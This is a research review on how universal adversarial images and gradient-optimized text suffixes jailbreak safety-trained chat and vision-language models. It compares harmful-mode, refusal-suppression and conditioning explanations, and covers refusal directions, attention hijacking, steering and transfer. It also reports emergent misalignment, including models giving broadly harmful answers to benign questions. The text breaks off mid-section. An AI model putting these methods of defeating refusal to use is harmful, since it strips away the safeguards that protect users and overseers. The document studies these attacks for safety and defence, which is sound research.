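# Whether adversarial inputs carry a general harmfulness that models attach to any request

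## The claim, its rivals and the terms needed to test them

An adversarial input is an image or string of text, found by optimization, that makes a machine-learning model behave in a way its developers trained it to avoid. For chat models, this usually means complying with a harmful request. A language model that has only learned to predict web text follows instructions poorly and reproduces much of the web's abusive language, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, it learns from instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it shifts toward answers that human raters prefer. A model with this safety training will explain the benefits of yoga but refuse to help with arson. An input that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak.

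Some jailbreaks work on many requests. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimized a single image on 66 derogatory sentences. The image also made a model more likely to write disinformation and advice on violent crime, which those sentences did not cover. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found something similar with text. They optimized 1,200 unintelligible suffixes, each against a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. An input's universality is the share of requests it works on. For most suffixes this was more than 2%, and for the strongest it was 20 to 60%.

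An attacker optimizes an image by using the model's gradients to adjust the pixel values in small steps until some chosen text becomes a likely output. Text comes in discrete units, so to optimize a text input, the attacker swaps units and keeps the swaps that make the chosen output more likely. That output is typically an agreeable opening to the answer.

Neither the image nor the strings contain a request that a reader could find in them. The harmful goal arrives with the user's own words, and yet one and the same addition opens the way to answers about quite different things. A natural explanation is that the input carries harmfulness in general, without a goal, and that the model joins it to whatever request follows. That explanation rests on three premises:

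1. The input is intent-free. It contains no particular request or goal.
2. What the input does carry is harmfulness, as opposed to permission, agreement or mere distraction.
3. The model binds the input's effect to the content of the particular request. (Binding is weak if the effect is the same for every request and strong if it depends on the request.)

The premises can fail separately. An image that only stopped the model from refusing would be intent-free but carry no harmfulness. An image that made the model produce abuse in response to any question would carry harmfulness, but the model would not be attaching it to the question.

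The intent-free premise also separates these inputs from the many jailbreaks that hide the harmful goal inside the input, for instance by writing the request as code or drawing it as a picture of text. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction among attacks on vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Attacks that put the request into the picture need a new picture for every request, whereas a universal image only has to be made once. The two kinds of input can be told apart by keeping the input and changing the accompanying request. If the harmful topic stays the same, the goal was in the input, and general harmfulness isn't needed to explain the result.

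### Three explanations

Qi and colleagues propose the harmful-mode explanation for their own attack. They compare the attack to prompt tuning, in which engineers optimize part of a model's input instead of its weights, with much the same effect as retraining. On this view, the derogatory sentences serve as a few examples of how a "malicious mode" behaves, and the model generalizes from them. If that is right, the input should push answers toward harm whatever the user asks, and inputs made from harmful material should work better than inputs made from anything else.

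Under the refusal-suppression explanation, all the harm comes from the request. The model can already write the harmful answer, and the input only weakens the signal that triggers refusal. If so, it should be possible to make such an input without harmful material. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversarial string weakened an internal refusal signal in this way, but the study covered only one string and one small model.

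The generic-conditioning explanation involves nothing specific to safety, and it has two versions. In the first, a model trained to predict the next token continues toxic text toxically. Kim and colleagues gave two vision-language models an unaltered image and the openings of sentences. Almost none of the continuations were harmful after the mildest openings, compared with about 20% after the most toxic ones. They argue that images optimized on toxic text mostly amplify this tendency. In their tests, such images had much less effect on benchmarks where only 1.5 to 4% of the prompts were explicitly toxic. However, that comparison used a classifier of toxic language, which can give politely worded dangerous instructions a low score, so the images may have more effect than the drop suggests.

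The other version is that adversarial strings crowd out the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that their strings dominate the model's processing just before the answer begins, while the request's contribution nearly vanishes. This explanation is hard to distinguish from refusal suppression. If refusal depends on information from the request, anything that crowds out the request will also weaken the refusal signal, and Arditi and colleagues did observe both effects together. The two explanations differ in whether any sufficiently dominant text would work, or only text with a special effect on refusal.

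| Explanation | Refusal signal on a harmful request | Answer to a harmless request | Harmful material in the making of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mode | Falls, or the mode overrides it | Harmful, and about the request | Should help |
| Refusal suppression | Falls | Ordinary | Unnecessary |
| Generic conditioning | Falls, if at all, as a side effect | Ordinary, or text that ignores the request | Matters only as text to continue |

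Nothing prevents an input from working in more than one of these ways.

### Looking inside the model

A chat model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software places fixed tokens around the user's message, and the ones between the end of the message and the start of the answer are the chat-template tokens. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that an attacker who controls the message still cannot alter these tokens, so an adversarial input can act only from within the message.

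The model keeps a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Attention is the only part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions. An adversarial string can therefore affect the answer only through attention from later positions.

Many researchers suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. A linear probe tests for such a direction by taking a weighted sum of a vector's entries and comparing it with a threshold. If this separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the vector contains information about harmfulness, though the model may not use it.

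The commonest way to find a direction is the difference of means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

Researchers can use $v$ to intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha v$, where the size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and its sign sets which way it goes. Ablation removes the direction by replacing $x$ with $x - (\hat v \cdot x)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. The result has no component along $v$. Arditi and colleagues call their $v$ the refusal direction because adding it makes models refuse harmless requests and ablating it stops them refusing harmful ones. *Beyond a Single Direction*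 (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, that reasoning disrupts this simple kind of steering.

The formula can confuse harmfulness with refusal, because a safety-trained model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two by applying the same subtraction at different tokens. They obtained a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's message and a distinct refusal direction at the chat-template tokens.

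Reading a direction and steering with it can also give very different results, so good detection is weak evidence that a direction controls the behaviour it detects. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that supply the start of the model's answer, a monitor on the harm direction caught every harmful prompt under attack and raised no false alarms. Adding the same direction at its best settings restored refusal on 71 to 83% of the harmful prompts but also made the model refuse 40 to 50% of the benign ones.

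### An illustration with two numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that two numbers describe a model's state after it has processed a request. The first is the model's reading of how harmful the request is, and the second is the strength of the refusal signal. The model refuses when the second number is at least 2. A harmful request at (4, 3) is therefore refused. If an adversarial input shifts the state by (0, −3), the request moves to (4, 0) and the model complies, although the harm reading is still 4. The same shift moves a harmless request from (0, 0) to (0, −3). The model would have complied with that request anyway, and the shift has not raised its harm reading.

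*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plotted real jailbreaks in a plane much like this one. A handwritten prompt telling the model to play a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm reading in place, as in the illustration. Among attacks that disguise the goal, rewording the request lowered the harm reading, while hiding it in code lowered both the harm reading and the refusal signal until the prompt sat close to benign ones. These results fit the distinction between intent-free and goal-hiding inputs, although the study did not include optimized strings. They also count against taking the threshold literally, since the reworded requests succeeded with the refusal signal still active.

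The harmful mode is hard to place in this plane. Moving a harmless request up the harm axis will not produce it, because that axis measures how harmful the model judges the request to be, not how disposed the model is to write something harmful. Steering along the harmfulness direction leads models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, which should, if anything, make them refuse. So "harmfulness" in the second premise has to mean a tendency to produce harm, which requires a third number to measure.

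### The harmless-request test

The most informative experiment pairs the adversarial input with a harmless request. If the input puts the model in a harmful mode, the answer should be harmful, but if it only suppresses refusal, the answer should be ordinary, because the model had no reason to refuse. The request must leave room for a harmful answer, so a request for advice would be suitable but an arithmetic problem would not. The input must also have been shown to work on harmful requests, since otherwise an ordinary answer would show only that the input was ineffective.

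Work on retrained models suggests that the test can distinguish the two states. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazi ideology, to a selection of benign questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Changes to the weights produced these states, so the results do not settle what an adversarial image or string does. However, the insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a harmful mode does not by itself produce compliance. An adversarial input that worked through such a mode would also have to overcome refusal.

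An ordinary answer to a harmless request does not rule out every kind of mode, because a model in a general state of compliance would give one too, as would a model whose refusal was suppressed. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered a Llama model toward a compliant persona, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so the steering was not simply subtracting refusal. Counting refusals alone would have overstated compliance, since 56% of the outputs under steering were degenerate and only 42% were real compliance.

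A harmful answer must also be interpreted carefully, because the attacker may have optimized for a fixed piece of harmful text. Carlini and colleagues paired images with benign conversations and made the models produce chosen toxic phrases every time. These phrases were unrelated to what the user had asked. The test therefore has to record both whether the answer is harmful and whether it addresses the request.

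Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to running this fuller version in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. They took jailbreak images made by Qi's method, asked three vision-language models ordinary questions about what the pictures showed, and had ChatGPT judge the answers. They describe the outputs as harmful, and ChatGPT found none of them relevant to the question. This looks like harm without binding, but the optimization had also badly damaged the pictures. The models recognized the original subject in at most 30% of cases, and a model can hardly answer a question about a picture it cannot make out. Harmless requests that do not depend on the image would make a cleaner test.

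The same study shows that binding is possible in principle, since an image can evidently carry a general property that a model then applies to the particular question. Zhang and colleagues also made images that carry a style or a slant, and one model answered in Spanish 80% of the time when it saw an image optimized for that. Across all the styles and slants, the judge rated about 96% of the answers relevant. However, these images were optimized on answers that fitted their questions, while Qi's were optimized on harmful sentences with no questions.

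## Images optimized on harmful text with no request

The image that Qi and colleagues made is the best candidate for harmfulness without a goal, because no request played any part in making it. They began with 66 derogatory sentences: 21 about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity as a whole. The sentences came from LLaMA-1, an early language model without safety training, and the researchers removed repetitive and harmless ones by hand. Call the sentences $y_1, \dots, y_{66}$, and let $p(y_i \mid x)$ be the probability that the attacked model writes $y_i$ when it receives the image $x$ and no instruction. The attack looks for the image

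$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $B$ is the set of images the attacker allows. This is the image that makes the summed log-probability of the sentences as high as possible. The formula has no term for a user's request. The request arrives only when the attacker uses the finished image and types a harmful instruction after it.

Qi and colleagues modelled the attack on prompt tuning, using the sentences as the examples to learn from. Examples in prompt tuning normally pair inputs with the right outputs, but this corpus has only outputs, so an image could fit it perfectly by making the model write abuse whatever the user asks. The objective doesn't imply that the same image should also make the model carry out unrelated instructions, and Qi and colleagues report being surprised that it did.

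### Compliance and toxicity in MiniGPT-4

Their main tests used MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to a chat model called Vicuna. Vicuna had learned to refuse harmful requests by training on recorded conversations with ChatGPT, and MiniGPT-4 leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged. The researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled 10 answers to each, and judged by hand whether each answer contained the harmful content requested. They compared an ordinary picture of a panda with several adversarial images. Some of these started from the panda, with a limit on how far any pixel could change, and another started from random noise with no limit.

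They also measured toxicity on the 1,225 most provocative sentence openings in the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. The model continued each opening, and an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored the continuation for six kinds of toxic language. In the table, the first four columns of figures show the percentage of answers that complied, and the last shows the percentage of continuations with at least one kind of toxicity.

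| Input | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Adversarial image, tightest limit | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial image, middle limit | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial image, loosest limit | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
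| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| Adversarial text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

The 66 sentences cover identity attacks and hostility to humanity, but not disinformation or violence. If they worked as examples of what to write, compliance should have risen most in the two categories they cover. It did rise somewhat more there in percentage points, but those categories also started lower and so had more room to rise. The image with no limit produced 83% of the possible increase over the baseline for disinformation and 68% for violence, compared with 71% for identity attacks and 54% for hostility to humanity. The last figure is unreliable, because every percentage in that column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the category had only three instructions. The topic of the sentences therefore seems to have made little difference to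 which requests the model accepted. This is equally consistent with a fully general harmful mode and with a loss of refusal.

The increase in toxic continuations varied much more by topic. With the same image, the share containing an identity attack rose from 2.7% to 17.4%, while the share containing sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. Threats rose from 2.0% to 7.0%. The overall increase was similar with a second classifier, Detoxify, from 29.1% to 61.0%. Qi and colleagues then ran another 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chat model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of the answers with an ordinary image and 23.2% with the adversarial one. Harassment rose from 5.1% to 15.6% and hate from 2.4% to 8.3%. Violence rose less, from 8.2% to 12.2%. A little self-harm content appeared with the adversarial image and none with the ordinary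 one, although no sentence in the corpus was about self-harm.

The text the model produces without a request therefore resembles the corpus much more than the requests it complies with do. One general harmfulness could perhaps produce both patterns, but so could a tendency to produce insults, learned from the sentences, combined with a separate weakening of refusal.

### The text attack with the same objective

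The last row of the table is the best reason to take the idea of two effects seriously. Qi and colleagues replaced the image with a text string of the same length in tokens and optimized it on the same 66 sentences with the same objective. Toxic continuations rose from 34.8% to 54.8%, but compliance with the violence and crime instructions fell from 50.1% to 24.0%.

They interpret the text attack as a weaker version of the image attack, and it did fit the sentences less well, despite taking about twelve times as much computation. But a weaker version of the same effect should still increase compliance, only by less, and here compliance fell to half the level of an unattacked model. The image with the tightest limit was about as toxic as the text string (53.6%) and about as good at obtaining identity attacks (61.5% against 58.5%), but the two inputs differ by 56 points on violence.

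A high toxicity score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has become more willing to help with harm. The harmful-mode explanation treats toxicity and willingness as effects of one state, but here one rose as the other fell. The identity-attack column may not measure willingness, because its instructions ask for the kind of sentence that the string was optimized to produce. A model that wrote abuse in reply to everything would score high on them. The rise in disinformation, from 48.9% to 68.9%, is harder to explain this way and suggests that the string did have some effect on compliance.

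Compliance with violent requests could have fallen because the model refused more often, or because it wrote something toxic that did not answer the instruction. Both are failures in the hand count. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) proposes a two-stage scoring scheme that would separate them if applied to the text attack. The first stage sorts answers into refusals, failures to follow the instruction and real successes, and the second measures how far a successful answer serves the harmful purpose. The comparison also relies on a single text attack, which used an optimizer published in 2020. Carlini and colleagues, who independently broke similar models with images in 2023, conjectured that better text attacks would achieve the same control over text-only models. A stronger optimizer might well have found a string that raised compliance too. The dissociation would still hold,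 because the weaker string raised toxicity without raising compliance.

### How much the experiment can support

Before any attack, MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers half the time when it was shown the panda picture and asked about violence or crime. A model this close to complying needs only a small disturbance, and any of the rival explanations could account for that. Results from a better-protected model would be stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA, another vision-language model, that they built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. Meta had trained this chat model with human feedback as well as instruction tuning. The share of LLaVA's continuations that were toxic rose from 9.2% to 52.3%, so the stronger training did not protect it. However, toxicity did not track compliance in the text attack, and the researchers judged compliance by hand only on MiniGPT-4. All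 of these models date from 2023, and the researchers call their evaluation a proof of concept.

Every sentence in the corpus was harmful, so the study cannot show that the harmfulness mattered. It lacked a control image optimized in the same way on 66 harmless sentences. If such an image left refusal intact, that would be good evidence for the harmful mode. If it worked as well as the original, the derogatory content would have been incidental to the jailbreak, even if it influenced the toxic continuations. The test with sentence openings does not settle the question, because the researchers chose openings that tend to draw toxic text from any model.

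The paper also doesn't measure what happened inside MiniGPT-4. The term "malicious mode" describes the outputs, and the mechanism proposed for it is borrowed from prompt tuning. That explanation could be right, but the experiment would have produced the same table if the image had weakened refusal and, separately, made insults more likely.

DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then restores it with an image generator, reduced the rate of toxic continuations under the image optimized with no limit on pixel changes from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the level of an ordinary picture. It was less dependable against the most subtly altered panda image, where the rate remained between 37.5% and 49.8%. The effect must come from a fine pattern of pixel values that does not survive the restoration, which supports the premise that the image contains no request. It also raises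 the question of whether such a pattern can mean anything, harmful or otherwise, outside the model it was made for.

### Transfer between models

If the image carried harmfulness the way an insulting sentence does, other models should respond to it too. Qi and colleagues tested their images on two models besides the one attacked and report that toxicity rose consistently. But their summary includes only the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and the full results are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

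| Image optimized on | Image shown to | Without attack | Range over the four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 50.7–57.5 |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7–46.5 |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2–52.4 |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 29.7–44.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2 | 6.5–17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2 | 6.6–20.6 |

The images transferred well from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, which both use a version of Vicuna. Between other pairs of models, some images made the second model slightly less toxic than before, including three of the four images optimized on LLaVA and tested on MiniGPT-4.

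Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested for transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 models. They used a stricter measure of success than toxicity: Claude 3 Opus had to judge an answer both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful purpose. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimized against, on many different requests. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the attacked model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight on requests it had not been optimized for, but failed on every model outside the group.

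The exceptions all involved near-copies. One image raised the score from about 15% to between 40 and 60% on models that started from the same weights as the attacked model but saw some extra training data. On the attacked model, the score was about 87.5%. Further training of the attacked model itself weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. Images optimized on eight close relatives of a target transferred to it almost perfectly, except when the target's image connection had gone through a separate first stage of training.

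That last exception gives a clue to the cause. A vision-language model has a connector, a small network that turns the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. In the two-stage procedure, developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image information enters the language model is critical for transfer. They also suggest that images offer an optimizer too much freedom. A short adversarial string has fewer than $10^{100}$ possible values, and the images they optimized have about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many candidates, an optimizer can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without exploiting anything that models have in common. This would explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one.

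Text jailbreaks can transfer even between models where image jailbreaks transfer poorly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports such transfer among 16 vision-language models, from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used, when the models receive no image. It also reports some sign of stronger transfer between models that share a language model. Its explanation is that text attacks act on data that every model receives in the same form, while image attacks act on representations specific to each model. The poor transfer of image jailbreaks may be a limit of the older methods, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer much better.

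How much does this damage the harmful-mode explanation? It rules out the simplest version, in which the pixels carry a harmful meaning that any competent model could read. It leaves room for a version in which many models have a similar harmful state and each needs its own pixel pattern to reach it. There is a further difficulty in applying the transfer results to the original image. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized theirs with requests present, so that each target answer had the form

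$$p(\text{harmful answer}_n \mid \text{harmful request}_n, x)$$

Optimizing such an image directly rewards preserving the request and defeating the refusal. Optimizing an image on bare sentences doesn't reward either, and the resulting image might depend on something more general. The earlier study found modest transfer of toxicity and the later one found no jailbreak transfer, but these results are compatible because the studies measured different things with differently made images.

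### Harmful states that other methods can produce

Research outside the study of images supports the idea of a general harmful state. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two later studies produced similar effects without permanently changing the answering model's weights, so they are closer to the case of an adversarial input.

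Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, condensed the effect of such training into a steering vector. They trained a copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, gave the original and the copy the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference between their residual streams. Adding this vector to the original model while it processed a request made it write coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. The rate of such answers rose from zero to 23% on one benchmark and 35% on the other, compared with 20% and 29% for the copy itself. In a separate series of tests, the rate peaked at 37% with moderate steering and was zero at the highest strength because only 4 of 313 answers were still coherent.

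The steered model's answers also contained less irrelevant code than the retrained copy's. On a 100-point scale for stray programming content, harmful answers on the first benchmark averaged 11 for the steered model and 40 for the copy. The vector apparently kept something general from the training but lost much of the coding task, and the model combined this general part with whatever the user had asked. This nearly matches the three premises, except that it involves a vector instead of an image.

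Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a vector that only suppressed refusal would also have produced more harmful answers in all 16 categories. Cao and colleagues found that vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so retraining alone is not the cause. But there is some reason to suspect that the insecure-code vector also weakens refusal, since the steered model answered certain requests that the retrained copy refused. Better evidence for a harmful mode would come from harmless questions. According to Cao and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan found in 2025 that vectors which steer a model toward vulnerable code can also elicit harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

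Written examples provide a cleaner case. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt and continue it without further training, and Afonin and colleagues showed that a few narrow examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour spread to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes this spread. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight answers containing reckless advice on either finance or extreme sports. The same answers were presented either as the assistant's earlier replies to users or as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. The model then answered questions on other subjects.

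On 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, medicine or crime, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial replies and 31.4% after the sporting ones. When the same advice appeared word for word in documents, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%. An explicit instruction to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate to 54.3% for both subjects. The same instruction with harmless documents of matching length produced no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers therefore required both harmful content and a reason to treat it as behaviour to continue.

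These results include a test with harmless requests, which the image studies mostly lack. The model's answers were harmful and relevant to the question. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, it recommended breaking off contact with friends and family at home. Something in the prompt had given the model a reckless disposition with no particular goal, which it applied to a new problem.

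The finding about framing may even help the case for the adversarial image. The image was optimized to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce the 66 sentences, not to have it read them, so they are more like the assistant's earlier replies than like the documents. If that resemblance is more than superficial, an image of this kind could lead a model to continue as if it had already been behaving harmfully.

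There are good reasons not to rely on it, however. Susceptibility varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none in an initial screen. A range of open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent effect. The vision-language models in the image attack were open models of an earlier generation. Liu and colleagues also concede that ordinary instruction-following would predict their main result, because a model will behave badly if it continues bad behaviour but not if it continues good behaviour. On that interpretation, the general harmful state is a special case of imitation that generic conditioning would explain.

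### Whether the images produce the same state

Even a firmly established harmful state would not explain the image attack, because different internal changes can lead to the same harmful answer. The optimization favours any change that makes 66 insulting sentences more likely. A general malicious disposition would do that, but so would a higher probability for hostile vocabulary, a weaker tendency to refuse, or an image so dominant that the rest of the context has almost no effect. The known symptoms also do not match very well, since the written examples produced bad advice on the question asked, whereas images made by this method can make the model lose track of the user's instruction.

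The obvious remedy is to find the harmful state inside a model and check whether an adversarial image puts the model into it. The first step has already proved difficult for the state that written examples produce. In the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished prompts with harmful examples and an instruction to continue them. It was present for new financial examples and carried over to sports. But steering with it failed. Subtracting the direction lowered misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, and the largest dose did no better than control directions. Adding it produced no extra misalignment. They conclude that the direction correlates with the state, with no evidence that it causes it.

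The nearest thing to a direct measurement for images comes from Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They gave vision-language models openly harmful requests with various pictures, and sorted the cases by whether the model refused or complied. They then took the difference of means between the two groups at the last token of the input. Scaled to length one, it is a jailbreak direction $d$. For any input they could now calculate how far the image had moved the model along it:

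$$s = \big(h(\text{image}, \text{text}) - h(\text{text})\big) \cdot d$$

Here $h$ is the internal vector at a given layer, and the subtraction removes the text's own contribution. In the middle and later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this shift was larger when the model complied than when it refused. This was true for pictures of the harmful subject, pictures of written keywords, and a set of attacks including one made with gradients. Subtracting the shift during processing made three models substantially safer and preserved their performance on ordinary tasks, so the shift's direction has some causal role.

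Cases where models complied with harmful requests formed a group separate from both refusals and answers to benign requests. This is evidence against the idea that jailbroken models simply treat the request as innocent. Wei and colleagues call the group a distinct jailbreak state, in which the model detects the harm but does not refuse.

This shift may reflect a missing refusal rather than the harmful mode. Because $d$ comes from comparing harmful requests that the model answered with harmful requests that it refused, it will pick up a missing refusal at least as readily as a malicious disposition. Blank images can weaken refusal in the same model, which makes this explanation plausible. The study also did not use the image optimized on 66 sentences. Benign inputs showed almost no shift, as expected if the state arose only when there was something to refuse. A harmful mode should move the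 model even when an adversarial image accompanies a harmless request, but the benign inputs were ordinary pictures from standard benchmarks and did not include that combination.

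## What universal text suffixes do to the refusal signal

Text suffixes allow a more direct test than images do, because several research groups have measured the refusal signal with a suffix in the prompt. If suffixes work by suppressing refusal, the signal must fall whenever a suffix succeeds, but it need not fall if they work by putting the model in a harmful mode. Nearly all of these studies made their suffixes with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap.

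### The refusal direction and a single suffix

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every chat-template token after the instruction, which gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. They tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that was best at stopping refusals when ablated and causing them when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

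The direction's effects on harmful and harmless requests held in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token position for 100 harmful instructions, and added it at the layer it came from for 100 harmless ones. Adding it made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga can be dangerous.

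In the largest model of each family, deleting the refusal direction from the weights changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness, which includes some questions close to topics that models refuse, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Making a model comply therefore doesn't require changing it broadly, and an input that only lowered this one signal could work as a jailbreak.

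Arditi and colleagues examined how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They chose a suffix known to work on many requests and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of 128 harmless instructions.

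The random suffixes show that not just any gibberish after a request weakens the signal. The adversarial suffix probably weakens it by drawing attention away from the instruction. An attention layer has several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

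This is what refusal suppression predicts. But the experiment used one suffix and one model, so, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, it establishes only that a suffix can work this way. Researchers would need to test many more suffixes to learn whether this is typical and whether it explains why some suffixes work on so many requests.

### How a suffix displaces the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the larger sample, with 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B. These came from 300 GCG runs, including intermediate steps, so they are not fully independent. Combining them with the 741 harmful instructions gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored the harmful quality of each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.65 counted as successes. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions, or about 15. Even that rate needs explaining, because GCG does not optimize suffixes for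 instructions outside the run.

A suffix can act only through later tokens that attend to it, so the researchers traced its influence with attention knockout. For 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in all layers, and counted how many attacks then failed. Blocking the chat-template tokens made nearly every attack fail, while blocking the opening tokens of the answer did so only occasionally.

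The researchers tested whether the knockout works only by preventing the model from beginning its answer with an agreeable word. When they forced the answer to begin with an agreeable word or with neutral tokens, the knockout still defeated almost all the attacks. Even when they supplied a whole agreeable opening, it defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

The knockout shows that the chat-template tokens must receive something from the suffix for the attack to work. To test whether this is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They assembled 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair shared an instruction, but one prompt had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. They ran the failing prompt and replaced the attention output at its chat-template tokens with the values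 from the successful prompt. Most of the failing prompts then produced a harmful answer. Extending the replacement to the first few tokens of the answer made harmful answers slightly more common.

This places the decisive effect in a few tokens before the answer starts. The effect may still depend on the goal, because the two prompts shared an instruction and the copied values could have included information about it. Copying values between prompts with different instructions would have tested this. If the model had then answered the instruction in the prompt that received the values, the suffix's effect could have been separated from any particular goal.

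#### The dominance score

The vector that attention adds at a chat-template token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens it draws on. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure how much of the sum comes from a given group of tokens, such as the suffix or the instruction. Let $Y$ be the whole vector that attention adds at the last chat-template token, and let $Y_T$ be the part contributed by the tokens in group $T$, added up over all heads. The dominance score of the group is

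$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The tokens' scores add up to 1. Suppose $Y$ is (5, 0), the sum of (4, 3) from the suffix and (1, −3) from the instruction. The suffix then scores 20/25, or 0.8, and the instruction scores 0.2. The second entries cancel and don't affect either score.

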